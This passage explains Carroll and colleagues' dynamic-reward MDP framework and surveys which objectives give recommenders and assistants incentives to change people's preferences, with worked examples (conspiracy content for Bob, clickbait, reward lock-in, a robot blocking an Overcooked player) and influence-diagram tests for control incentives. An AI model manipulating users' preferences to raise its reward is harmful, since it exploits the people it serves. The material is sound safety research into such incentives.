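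Carroll and colleagues also imagine a single DR-MDP that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's. They claim that any U(ξ) would lead to the wrong behaviour in one of the cases. This claim is too strong if the external state records which person the AI is dealing with, because an objective could then use natural Bob's scores for Bob and energized Diana's scores for Diana. Their argument rules out only general objectives that ignore such labels. They accept that a designer can easily write a special objective for simple examples like these, but they doubt that anyone could do so for every kind of influence a system might have in open-ended use.

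The argument also works only if the two verdicts are opposite, which Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument. Their own assessments are more cautious. They mark showing Bob conspiracy theories as undesirable and leaving him alone as desirable, but nudging Diana as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. By those assessments, a designer could leave both people alone without making a clear mistake. Someone who thinks nudging tired Diana is paternalistic would make the same choice.

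Diana's later approval doesn't settle the matter. One test of whether a nudge is legitimate is whether the person nudged thinks it is. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that this test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge changes the person's values, because the person may then approve only because their values changed. Energized Diana and influenced Bob might both approve for that reason.

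Even if the verdicts really are opposite, the natural explanation is still the missing fact that conspiracy theories mislead people and exercise doesn't. *Moral Change or Noise?* describes a similar problem with real participants, some of whom used fewer features of the cases in later sessions. An AI has reason to disregard this change if they had stopped deliberating over all the information, but it should follow their later decisions if they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer has to know why the participants changed to choose between these responses.

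The state description is incomplete, but completing it would not be enough. Suppose the designer adds to the external state a variable that records whether content is misleading. Bob's and Diana's cases are then mathematically different, so a rule can treat them differently. But someone still has to decide that approval won by misleading a person doesn't count. An ordinary MDP avoids this decision because its one reward function is supposed to contain everything that matters about an outcome. A DR-MDP has several reward functions, and the people who supply them may also disagree about the new variable. Influenced Bob could agree that misleading content deserves the lowest possible score and still ask for more conspiracy theories, because he doesn't think they mislead anyone.

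## What does an AI do under each way of scoring a changing reward?

A designer who knows both of Bob's reward functions, and which content is misleading, still has to choose an objective for the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the score for step t under preference state θ, and Σ sums over all H steps, numbered 0 to H − 1. The AI maximizes the expected value of the result.

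| Objective | Formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θ_t, t) | The person's preferences at each step score that step. |
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | The preferences the person ends up with score every step. |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The preferences the person starts with score every step. |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σ Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) | The preferences the person would have had by that step without the AI score it. |
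| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θ_t, t), using only policies that leave the probabilities of (θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁) as they are under inaction | Real-time reward, with a ban on influence. |
| Myopic reward | r(θ_t, t), separately for each t | The AI picks the best action for the present step and ignores the rest. |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) | One preference state, which the designer picks, scores every step. |
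| ParetoUD | Find a policy that every θ scores at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without loss to another | No reachable preference state is left worse off than under inaction, and Pareto efficiency breaks ties. |

Real-time, final, initial, natural-shifts and privileged reward each score a whole trajectory with one number, as an objective normally does. Myopic reward scores one step at a time, while the constrained rule and ParetoUD place conditions on the whole policy.

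### Bob under the main objectives

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system is scored by real-time reward over H steps. Always showing him conspiracy content earns −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, and doing nothing earns 10H. With two steps the system therefore leaves him alone, and with three or more the best policy is to convert him and never stop. Pausing lowers the total, because influenced Bob gives each pause −100 and the system then has to convert him again.

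The case for final reward is that people refine their judgements over time, so hindsight gives the best evaluation. But the AI can affect which reward function the person ends up with. If it always shows the content, influenced Bob scores the whole run, including the step that converted him, so the total is 100H and natural Bob's −100 is not counted. If it does nothing, natural Bob scores the run at 10H. Influence therefore scores higher even with a horizon of one step, by 100 to 10.

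Under initial reward, the system leaves natural Bob alone, for a total of 10H, and shows influenced Bob conspiracy content at every step, for a total of 100H. Myopic reward leads to the same behaviour, since at each step the system does what Bob likes at that moment. Under privileged reward, the system either protects natural Bob or serves influenced Bob, depending on the designer's choice of θ*.

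### How the horizon affects influence

The threshold of three steps in Bob's case is an instance of a common pattern. Influencing someone may cost reward at first and repay it later, so a longer horizon gives the AI more time to recover the cost. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this as their Theorem 1. It covers finite DR-MDPs that meet these conditions:

- There are two preference states, which can be called "before" and "after", and the person starts in "before".
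- Nothing happens by chance.
- The only way into "after" is for the AI to take a particular action in an external state that it can reach.
- The person can never return to "before".

The theorem compares long-run averages of real-time reward per step. Suppose some policy earns a higher average once the person is in "after" than any policy can earn by leaving them in "before". Then, for a long enough horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive, meaning that every optimal policy changes the person's preferences.

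The proof constructs a policy that does better than leaving the person alone. The AI takes the shortest route to the influence action, performs it, and then follows the policy with the high average. The route takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward the AI gives up along the way is fixed, while the gain afterwards grows with every step. If the difference between the averages exceeds some ε > 0, the lead over any given non-influencing policy eventually exceeds ε times the horizon. The published proof then uses a horizon long enough to beat all the non-influencing policies at once, on the ground that there are finitely many of them.

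That last step is valid if the AI's action depends only on the current state. If the policy can also depend on how much time is left, there is no fixed finite list of policies to check. The conclusion still holds, because a long run through a finite deterministic model consists almost entirely of loops. Using the time left can therefore add only a bounded amount to the total from repeating the best loop.

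The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. The direct calculation still gives the result, and the threshold would be the same if his conversion were permanent, since he never goes back under the best policy.

How long is "long enough" depends heavily on the reward values. Suppose influenced Bob gave conspiracy content 11 points instead of 100, one more than natural Bob gives inaction. Always showing it would then earn 11H − 111, which overtakes the 10H from inaction only at the 112th step. A designer could respond to the theorem by keeping the horizon short.

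A short horizon also rules out any influence that takes more steps than the AI plans for. But some influence raises reward immediately and does harm later. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement now, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later engagement falls. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait, while one that always plans further ahead, replanning at each step, shows news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

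If the longer horizon has a fixed end, the best policy under real-time reward is still to switch from news to clickbait at the last step, because the resulting loss of trust comes too late to affect the total reward. A longer horizon may also let the system discover strategies that a one-step system could not carry out, such as making the user addicted.

The effect of a longer horizon need not go in one direction. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the AI must commit at the start either to doing nothing or to influencing the person. Doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by one each time. With a horizon of one step, influence is impossible, because the person's preferences change only after the second step. With horizons of two to five, influence is possible but scores lower than doing nothing. It scores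 higher with horizons of six to fifteen, then lower again at sixteen. In a more contrived example, influence is optimal exactly when the horizon is odd. Carroll and colleagues expect real cases to be simpler, but a designer who doesn't know the payoffs still can't tell whether a given horizon makes influence optimal.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender that picks one video at a time looks myopic, even if it picks the one with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Those predictions depend on what the user and the system do after the current video. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining the recommender on data from its own latest version, it will converge on the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session. This assumes accurate predictions and a stable environment, and a real platform can't count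 on either.

### Scoring by the preferences a person starts with

Scoring by the initial reward looks like a more direct solution than a short horizon, but the argument for it fails in two ways. The argument is that if later preferences don't count, the AI should gain nothing by changing them.

First, the AI may benefit from preventing a change. Suppose the system starts with influenced Bob, and at each step there is a small chance that he loses interest in conspiracy theories on his own. He then becomes natural Bob, who wants the system to leave him alone. Under initial reward, the best policy is to convert him again, because influenced Bob's scores still apply. Carroll and colleagues call keeping a person unnaturally in one preference state "reward lock-in", a term adapted from "value lock-in", which usually refers to AI fixing the values of a whole society. Periodically relearning Bob's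 preferences may not help, because the system will have kept him influenced and he will ask for more of the same.

An example from the cooking game Overcooked shows how lock-in can affect someone with harmless preferences. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and earns the team 25 points. A player who enjoys only plates can get 1 extra point of enjoyment per soup, while one who enjoys only onions can get 3. Under real-time reward, the robot therefore has an incentive to block a plate lover from the plates until they take up onions. Under initial reward, it has an incentive to keep the same player away from onions. Carroll and colleagues imagine the player wandering into a far corner of the kitchen and deciding to bring back an onion. The robot gets in the way because the delivery, though it would help the team, would also move θ from 0 to 0.5, and the player would then want to spend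 more time on onions and less on plates.

Second, the AI may gain by pushing the person away from the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and loses the ambition. His original reward function gives a high score to a life of poetry, so under initial reward the best policy is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him.

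As a poet, Derek scores each step at −10. Initial reward would lead to the same policy even if that score were −1,000, because unhappy Derek's scores don't count. Real-time reward counts them, so the assistant leaves Derek alone. Choosing ambitious Derek as the privileged preference state would not help him either, because the calculation is the same as for initial reward.

### Using inaction as a guide

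Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by scoring each step with the reward function the person would have had at that step without the AI. If Bob starts out influenced and the system does nothing, he will be natural from the second step on. Influenced Bob's reward function therefore scores the first step, and natural Bob's scores the rest. Over three steps, the best policy is to show him conspiracy content once more and then stop, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120. Under initial reward, the best policy would keep him influenced throughout.

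This works only if the system fixes its standard at the start. If it replans from scratch before every step, it takes the present Bob as its starting point each time. Influenced Bob then always scores the present step, so the system always shows the content and he is locked in.

Natural-shifts reward doesn't help Derek either. Without the AI he would stay ambitious, so it scores every step by the reward function he has when ambitious, and the assistant makes him a poet. An AI can still change how a person develops when its scores are based on how that person would have developed without it.

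Constrained real-time reward does stop it, by excluding every policy that changes the probabilities of the person's preference states, so the system can't convert Bob and the assistant can't make Derek a poet. But the AI also can't improve anyone's preferences, even if everyone concerned would welcome it. A tutor who gets a pupil interested in mathematics breaks the rule. Kanwal and Tran point out that many institutions shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach fairness or public health campaigns discourage smoking.

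### ParetoUD: influence that every self accepts

ParetoUD permits influence if none of the person's possible selves would prefer inaction. Carroll and colleagues proposed it to avoid having to specify which influence is legitimate. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that a policy's expected total reward is at least as high as inaction's when evaluated from every reachable preference state. Inaction always passes this test. Pareto efficiency then removes any passing policy if another passing policy scores higher from at least one preference state and no lower from any other.

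In Bob's case only inaction qualifies. Each showing of conspiracy content lowers natural Bob's total, so he objects to any policy that shows it, even with a small probability. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 per step, the lowest score he can give, but inaction still qualifies because the rule only requires that neither self do worse than under inaction.

The result is different for Taylor's choice between cooking and teaching. All three versions of Taylor rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so persuading Taylor to take up either career passes the test, and inaction is not Pareto efficient. Both kinds of persuasion are Pareto efficient because the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is better. ParetoUD therefore requires the AI to act, even though the case is normatively ambiguous.

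ParetoUD doesn't determine which career to choose. Choosing by coin toss would also satisfy it, whatever the coin's odds. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods from social choice theory, which studies how to combine different people's preferences, might divide the gains fairly among the selves. Such methods often require comparing the size of one self's gain with another's, whereas ParetoUD compares each self's scores only with one another.

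The rule's main drawback is its conservatism. A single reachable self who prefers inaction can block a policy, even if every other self would gain enormously. A more persuasive AI can bring about more preference states, and each one adds a condition its policy must meet. So a system that could turn Alice into someone who resents all advice might have to stop advising her, even if it would never change her in that way. Where inaction is the only policy left, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

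But ParetoUD is not always cautious. In a less realistic example, Charlie always drinks one unit less water a day than he wants to. He wants two units and drinks one, which gives him a score of −1. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three, so he drinks two. This outcome scores a perfect 0 under his original preferences but −5 under his new ones, partly because the anxiety itself is bad for him.

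ParetoUD still recommends making him anxious. Each version of Charlie compares drinking two units of water with drinking one, and two is closer to the target in every case. The penalty for anxiety is part of the preference state that does the scoring, so it cancels out of the comparison. The test doesn't measure whether Charlie would like to become more anxious, because a reward function in a DR-MDP can't score a change of preference state. Real-time reward includes the drop from −1 to −5, so an AI that maximizes it leaves him alone.

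### The five examples side by side

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy under each objective for Bob, Derek, the clickbait user, Diana and Charlie. The results below assume that Bob starts natural, Derek ambitious, the clickbait user trusting and Diana tired. They also assume a horizon long enough to make influence worthwhile in Bob's and Diana's cases, and a horizon of two steps for the clickbait user. A cross marks behaviour Carroll and colleagues consider undesirable. Privileged reward is missing because its results depend on the state the designer picks.

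| Objective | Bob | Derek | Clickbait user | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert ✗ | Leave alone | News, then clickbait | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Final | Convert ✗ | Encourage, then stop ✗ | News | Nudge | Leave alone |
| Initial | Leave alone | Encourage ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Leave alone | Raise target to 3 |
| Natural-shifts | Leave alone | Encourage ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Leave alone | Raise target to 3 |
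| Constrained real-time | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Myopic | Leave alone | Encourage ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Leave alone | Raise target to 4 ✗ |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone | Leave alone | News | Leave alone | Raise target to 3 |

Final reward gives the strangest result for Derek. The assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops. This scores well only because he becomes ambitious again when the encouragement ends, and his ambitious reward function, which approves of all the poetry, is then used to score the whole run. The reward function he had while he was an unhappy poet doesn't affect the score.

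Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD have no crosses. News counts as inaction in the clickbait example, so the AI always takes the default action under constrained real-time reward. Under ParetoUD, it departs from the default only for Charlie. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. The five small examples are meant only to show that an objective sometimes fails, and they can't establish how often it would fail in use.

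The crosses are also Carroll and colleagues' own moral judgements, and they say that readers may disagree. Where several policies tie for best, they list the one that seems worst. This is why myopic reward gets a cross in Charlie's case, where all of a one-step system's options score the same. Derek's case is open to more serious dispute. He wanted to be a poet even if it made him miserable, so someone who respects that ambition might remove the crosses from his column.

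A reader who is sure that the trainer should get Diana off the couch will find only two objectives in the table that recommend it, real-time reward and final reward. Because Bob's case has the same numbers, these are also the only two under which the system converts him.

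## How do non-stationary, multi-objective and time-inconsistent models differ?

Bob's case is hard because his reward function changes, the system can cause the change, and each version of Bob judges the whole run. Several older decision models have one or two of these features. Writing these models as DR-MDPs makes it easier to see which feature causes which problem.

### Non-stationary MDPs: tastes that change with the clock

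In an ordinary MDP, the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and do not change over time. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such an MDP stationary, and any other non-stationary. In a non-stationary MDP, the reward function may change abruptly. For example, *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) uses a sequence of reward functions R₀, R₁, R₂, …, each replaced by the next at a certain time step.

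A system that learns while the world changes can use its past data only if the change is limited. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) describes a model by Lecarpentier and Rachelson in which the transition probabilities change smoothly. The paper then proposes capping the total change between training and use, which allows sudden shifts. A DR-MDP needs no such limit because its designer already knows the preference dynamics.

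A non-stationary MDP can be written as a DR-MDP in which the preference state θ is the time step and R_θ is the reward function for that step. Because θ goes up by one at every step whatever the AI does, it follows the same course under every policy. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP with this property "uninfluenceable". No objective can create an influence incentive in it, because no policy departs from the natural reward evolution.

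The designer still has to decide whose evaluation counts. Suppose Bob's tastes follow the clock: he is natural for the first two of three steps and influenced from the third step on, whatever the system shows him. The objectives now recommend three different policies:

- Real-time reward has the system do nothing twice and then show conspiracy content, for 10 + 10 + 100 = 120.
- Initial reward has it do nothing throughout, for 30.
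- Final reward has it show the content throughout, for 300.

The case is normatively ambiguous, just as it was when the system could convert Bob. A parent saving for a child's education has the same problem if the child's tastes will change on their own. The parent has to decide whether the money should go towards what the child wants now or what the child will want as an adult.

Some of the disagreement between objectives disappears. Constrained real-time reward agrees with real-time reward because every policy obeys its ban on influence. Natural-shifts reward also agrees with real-time reward, since Bob has the same preferences he would have had without the system. This last agreement depends on the change being certain. If Bob had an even chance of being natural or influenced at the third step, a system maximizing real-time reward would check which he was and act accordingly. Natural-shifts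 reward averages over both possibilities, which gives −45 for doing nothing and 0 for showing the content, so a system maximizing it would show the content even if Bob had stayed natural.

Researchers who use non-stationary MDPs rarely discuss which objective to choose because their usual measure of success, dynamic regret, already implies one. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses this measure and divides time into episodes, each with its own reward functions. Dynamic regret is the gap between the best possible score in each episode and the score the system achieved, added up over all episodes. Because each episode is scored by its own rewards, this amounts to real-time reward with the episode as the unit of time.

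Dynamic regret is a sensible measure if the reward changes come from outside, but some non-stationary models allow the system to influence them. In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023), the environment chooses new rewards at the start of each episode, and its choice may depend on everything that happened in earlier episodes. In the original Bob example, where the system can convert Bob, suppose each step is an episode and the system always shows conspiracy content. Its regret in the first episode is 110, because natural Bob gives the content −100 and would have given inaction 10. In every later episode Bob is influenced, so the content is the best choice and the regret is zero. The average regret over 100 episodes is 1.1, and it keeps shrinking as episodes are added. A developer who looked only at average regret would conclude that the system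 had adapted well to a change in Bob's tastes, and would miss that the system had caused the change.

### Multi-objective MDPs: several rewards and a set of weights

A multi-objective MDP gives one reward per objective at each step, instead of a single reward. The usual approach is to give each objective a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and maximize the weighted sum. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between problems where the weights are known in advance and problems where they are not. If they are known, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. If not, the designer can compute a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible choice of weights, and let the user pick later.

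Without any weights, the designer can still keep only the Pareto efficient policies, those that no other policy improves on for one objective without loss to another. This may rule out very little. Treat natural Bob's and influenced Bob's reward functions as two objectives. Each showing of conspiracy content costs natural Bob 110 and gains influenced Bob 200, so no policy improves one score without lowering the other, and every policy is Pareto efficient. (ParetoUD gets a definite answer in Bob's case only because it first discards policies that either Bob rates below inaction.)

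Weighting the two Bobs' scores gives an answer. If w is the weight on natural Bob, each showing changes the weighted sum by −110w + 200(1 − w). This change is positive when w is below about 0.65, so the system converts Bob if the weights are equal but not if natural Bob's weight is 0.7. The calculation requires the two Bobs' scores to be comparable, and somebody has to choose w.

Pettigrew has similarly proposed that people who make choices on behalf of their future selves should take a weighted average of those selves' utility functions. Carroll and colleagues think this is significant progress, but they warn that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may end up with inconsistent plans. They also doubt that weights and utilities can be cleanly separated. For example, Natural Bob's −100 for conspiracy content may already reflect how little he cares about pleasing a future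 conspiracy theorist.

One can write a multi-objective MDP as a DR-MDP by treating each preference state as a set of weights on the objectives. Natural Bob puts all the weight on the first objective, and influenced Bob puts it all on the second. The Overcooked player has three objectives, the team's score, onions delivered and plates delivered, with weights of 1, θ and 1 − θ. (Halving these weights so that they add up to 1 would change nothing.) The multi-objective model has no rule for how the weights change. A multi-objective planner takes θ as given and looks for the best way to cook, whereas the robot under real-time reward could also gain by raising θ.

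With fixed positive weights, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum is always Pareto efficient, which makes weighted sums attractive. Movable weights undermine this guarantee. In the earlier example, a person has a low-scoring and a high-scoring preference state and prefers inaction in both, so any fixed weights on these two selves favour inaction at every step. Real-time reward instead puts all the weight on whichever self is present, so the AI can gain by switching the person to the high-scoring self, even though both selves rate the result below inaction. The best policy under movable weights can therefore be one that no fixed weights would select.

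Carroll and colleagues similarly explain that in a DR-MDP, which reward functions should be used to evaluate a trajectory may depend on the trajectory itself, because the AI's actions determine which selves come into existence. A multi-objective MDP also doesn't record which reward function the person had at each step, and real-time, initial and final reward can't be calculated without that information. Turning Bob's case into a multi-objective MDP would preserve both of his scores for every event, but not which reward function he had at the time.

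The system that Liu and colleagues built shows how weights can change without leaving the scoring rule open. It concerns an artificial agent's own priorities, and a person's preferences play no part in it. The agent explores a grid and has to balance achievement, energy and safety. They trained it in two stages:

1. An inner controller learned how to act under any set of weights on the three objectives. They then froze it.
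2. An outer network learned to choose the weights from the agent's current state. Its only reward was 1 for each step the agent survived.

The outer network learned to switch priorities as the situation changed, without a programmed rule such as "put energy first when the battery is low". In the survival task, it did better than the fixed weights that Liu and colleagues tried.

As a DR-MDP, this agent has a preference state for every set of weights, and it can move between them because whatever changes its energy or position can also change its weights. Its preferences when hungry may conflict with its preferences when ambitious, but the conflict doesn't need to be resolved, because the whole run is judged by survival and the weights matter only as a means to it. This is close to privileged reward, except that survival is not one of the three objectives, so the standard used to judge the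 run need not match any preference state the agent is ever in.

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in simple environments they designed themselves. The results are evidence that an agent can learn useful weights once it has a higher goal. To treat Alice's wish for fast food and her wish for health in this way, a designer would have to find a higher goal for her, equivalent to survival. If that goal were long-term health, the early Alice's preference would always prevail, whereas if it were lifetime satisfaction, the assistant might soothe her worries and order the burger.

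### Time-inconsistent models: when "soon" becomes "now"

Suppose fast food on day 1 is worth 10 to Alice, and skipping it would make her feel better by 15 on day 2. These values never change, but Alice cares less about later rewards. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies the value by the same factor. If the factor is 0.9, then on day 0 the food is worth 9 to her and skipping it is worth 12.15. On day 1 they are worth 10 and 13.5. Skipping is 1.35 times as good on both days, so she never changes her mind.

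Strotz showed that only exponential discounting has this property. In another common model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the present counts in full and everything later takes an extra cut, called the present-bias factor. If r_k is the reward k days from now, b is the present-bias factor and δ is the ordinary daily factor, the value of a plan is

r₀ + b × (δr₁ + δ²r₂ + δ³r₃ + …).

Set b to 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ to 1:

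| | Fast food (10 on day 1) | Skipping it (15 on day 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen from day 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Seen from day 1 | 10 | 7.5 |

On day 0 Alice wants to skip the food. On day 1 she wants to eat it, though she has learned nothing new and nobody has influenced her.

Her response depends on whether she foresees this. A naive planner assumes that she will stick to today's plan, while a sophisticated planner knows that she won't. Suppose that on day 0 Alice can have an immediate treat worth 6 if she gives up both other options. Naive Alice turns it down because she expects to skip the fast food, which she values at 7.5. The next day she orders the food, which she valued at only 5 on day 0. Sophisticated Alice foresees that she will order the food, so she takes the treat.

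Suppose that Alice can also give up 1 unit of reward on day 0 to make fast food unavailable. Sophisticated Alice prefers this to the treat, since 7.5 − 1 = 6.5. Naive Alice sees no point in giving up reward for something she expects to do anyway. Strotz described both sophisticated responses, in which people either bind themselves in advance or consider only plans they will actually carry out. Robert Pollak later corrected part of Strotz's analysis. If this model fits Alice, her request that the assistant refuse her suggests that she is sophisticated.

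In a DR-MDP, Alice has a different preference state each day, and the passage of time moves her from one to the next. Her preferences are uninfluenceable unless the assistant can affect her impatience. To express the discounting model as a DR-MDP, the designer has to record the date in the external state, so that each day's Alice can tell how far away an event is. The designer also has to specify how each Alice scores past days, because the discounting formula does not. If day-2 Alice counts past pleasures in full, she compares 15 for having skipped the food with 10 for having eaten it. If she gives them no weight, she compares 15 with 0.

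Day-0 Alice and day-1 Alice have different best policies, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The assistant refuses the food under initial reward, by 7.5 to 5, and under real-time reward, by 15 to 10. Real-time reward removes the present bias from the calculation because each day's Alice scores that day's events at their full value, so a designer who chose it would have overruled day-1 Alice's impatience, perhaps without noticing. Under myopic reward, the assistant orders the food. ParetoUD also rules out refusing, if inaction means letting Alice order for herself, because refusing would leave day-1 Alice worse off by her own reward function.

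Carroll and colleagues point out that an AI assistant, unlike Alice, can commit itself to a plan, as long as she can't switch it off. This removes the problem of sticking to a plan, but the designer still has to decide which plan it should commit to. They also observe that economists who study weak will and self-control, beginning with Thomas Schelling, mostly choose cases such as smoking, in which the right choice seems clear and it is easy to side with the earlier self.

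A shift in discounting and a change in what someone values can both make a person reverse a decision. One way to tell them apart is to delay both options by the same amount. On day 1, Alice wants the food now, but if the choice were between 10 on day 8 and 15 on day 9, she would again prefer to wait, by 7.5 to 5. Influenced Bob, by contrast, would want conspiracy theories next week as much as he wants them today.

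A change in values can be just as predictable as time inconsistency, as with the Bob whose tastes follow the clock, so predictability doesn't distinguish the two. The practical difference is that Alice's selves share the values 10 and 15, which a designer could use without discounting, while natural and influenced Bob share no such values. Real people may be like both Alice and Bob at once. Carroll and colleagues note that discounting models explain people's choices well in many settings that interest economists but less well elsewhere.

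### Rewards that depend on history

People also rate the same event differently depending on what came before it. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone recently asked for it. An ordinary MDP cannot express this if its states describe only the present. The paper therefore defines a decision process with non-Markovian rewards, which is the same as an MDP except that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far as input.

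Standard methods for solving MDPs don't work on such a process directly, but they do once each state is enlarged with a label that records the relevant history. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) gives an example with two states, in one of which a goal is achieved. The reward comes only the first time the goal is reached. Adding one bit to record whether the goal has been reached before turns the two states into four, only one of which gives a reward. The reward then depends only on the current state, and every policy has the same value as in the original process.

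Finding a good label by hand can be difficult, so Bacchus and colleagues automated the search. The designer writes each reward as a formula about the past, such as "coffee arrives now, and a request came within the last three steps". The algorithm then works out what must have been true one step earlier. In this example, coffee must be arriving now and, one step ago, a request must have been new or at most two steps old. That condition leads to another about the step before, and so on until nothing is left to check. The conditions it collects become the labels. Rewards from several formulas can also be added together. If delivery within one step of a request earns one point, delivery within two earns another and delivery within three earns another, then coffee delivered after one step earns 3 points and coffee delivered after three steps earns 1.

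The proof of Theorem 2 restores the Markov property in the same way, but by storing the entire history, whereas the coffee robot only needs to remember how long ago a recent request was made.

A history-dependent process has one evaluator, so it becomes a DR-MDP with a single preference state once the label is part of the external state. Putting the label into θ instead can give absurd results. Suppose a hungry person scores breakfast at 5, a full person scores it at −1, and both score no breakfast at 0. An assistant has three chances to serve breakfast, and one breakfast fills the person until lunch. With the history in the external state, the best policy is to serve breakfast once. With "hungry" and "full" as preference states, optimizing real-time reward gives the same result. But an assistant optimizing initial reward serves three breakfasts, because the hungry self scores each of them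 at 5. An assistant optimizing final reward serves none, because any breakfast would leave the person full, and the full self scores even the first one at −1.

Carroll and colleagues think fullness should generally not count as a change of reward function. The breakfast example suggests testing whether the reward functions coincide once the external state records what changed. If the state records whether the person has eaten, a hungry person can agree that a second breakfast would be worth −1, so the hungry and full reward functions coincide and one preference state is enough. Recording whether Bob has been converted doesn't make his two reward functions coincide, because natural Bob objects to conspiracy content in either case.

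The table compares the models on four questions. "Self" means the person, or the agent, in one preference state.

| Model | Does the reward function change? | Can the agent cause the change? | Can one self judge another's time? | Is the scoring rule given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary MDP | Yes, over time | Usually not, though some versions allow it | In principle, but the usual measure ignores it | Yes, each period's own rewards score it |
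| Multi-objective MDP with fixed weights | No | No | No, objectives don't belong to particular times | Only once someone chooses the weights |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | The weights do, the survival reward doesn't | Yes, by changing its own state | No, survival judges every step | Yes, survival |
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | Only the weight on each date | No | Yes for later days; scores for past days must be added | No, each day's self ranks plans differently |
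| History-dependent rewards | No, but the score for an event depends on the past | It can change the score an event will get | No, there is only one evaluator | Yes |
| DR-MDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

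## What can influence diagrams show about an AI's reasons to change a person?

A designer needs every reward and probability in a DR-MDP to work out the best policy and find out whether the AI has a reason to change someone. A causal influence diagram records only which things affect which, so a designer can use it to check whether changing the person could affect the AI's score before knowing any of those numbers.

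### Drawing a recommender

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them instead to predict what a machine-learning system will do when its developers train it to maximize some objective. Their diagrams have three kinds of node, and the arrows between them never form a loop:

- Decision nodes are the agent's choices.
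- Utility nodes are the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes.
- Chance nodes are everything else.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the variable it starts from can causally affect that node, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses.

Take a recommender that shows one person two items and wants clicks. Its diagram has these arrows:

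- The person's first preference state, θ₀, and the first recommendation, A₀, both point to the first click, C₀.
- θ₀ and A₀ also point to the next preference state, θ₁, because what people see can change what they like.
- θ₁ and the second recommendation, A₁, point to the second click, C₁.
- Each click points to its own utility node, U₀ or U₁, which is 1 if the person clicks and 0 if not.
- C₀ points to A₁, because the recommender knows whether the person clicked before it chooses again.

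No arrow runs from θ₀ or θ₁ to a recommendation, because the recommender can't see preferences.

### The instrumental control incentive

Suppose the first recommendation is either a cooking video or an angry political clip, and the second is always a political clip. The person clicks on the cooking video with probability 0.5. They click on a political clip with probability 0.3 if it is their first, and 0.9 if an earlier one has made them angry. Starting with the clip gives 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 expected clicks, and starting with the cooking video gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so the recommender starts with the clip.

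Now imagine that the recommender shows the clip, but the person's preferences develop as if it had shown the cooking video. The expected number of clicks falls to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Because 0.6 differs from 1.2, the recommender has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive on θ₁. In general, an agent has this incentive on a variable X if, for some alternative decision d and under every optimal policy,

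E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U],

where U is total utility and both expectations take into account what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a designer can test for the incentive by looking only at the arrows. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. The theorem covers one decision at a time, so the designer has to assume some rule for later decisions, which then count as chance nodes. For the first recommendation, the test gives these results:

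- θ₀ has no arrows leading into it, so the recommender can have no control incentive on it.
- C₀ lies on the path A₀ → C₀ → U₀. An incentive is possible, and designers want it, because it leads the recommender to offer things that people click on.
- θ₁ lies on the path A₀ → θ₁ → C₁ → U₁, so an incentive to control the person's preferences is possible.
- C₁ lies on the same path.

The second recommendation can't affect θ₁, which comes before it. It may change the person's preferences afterwards, but no later click depends on them, so it creates no control incentive on preferences. A recommender that plans only one step ahead may still be unsafe. In Everitt and colleagues' own diagram, posts change the user's opinions before the user clicks, so even a single decision has a path to the click through those opinions.

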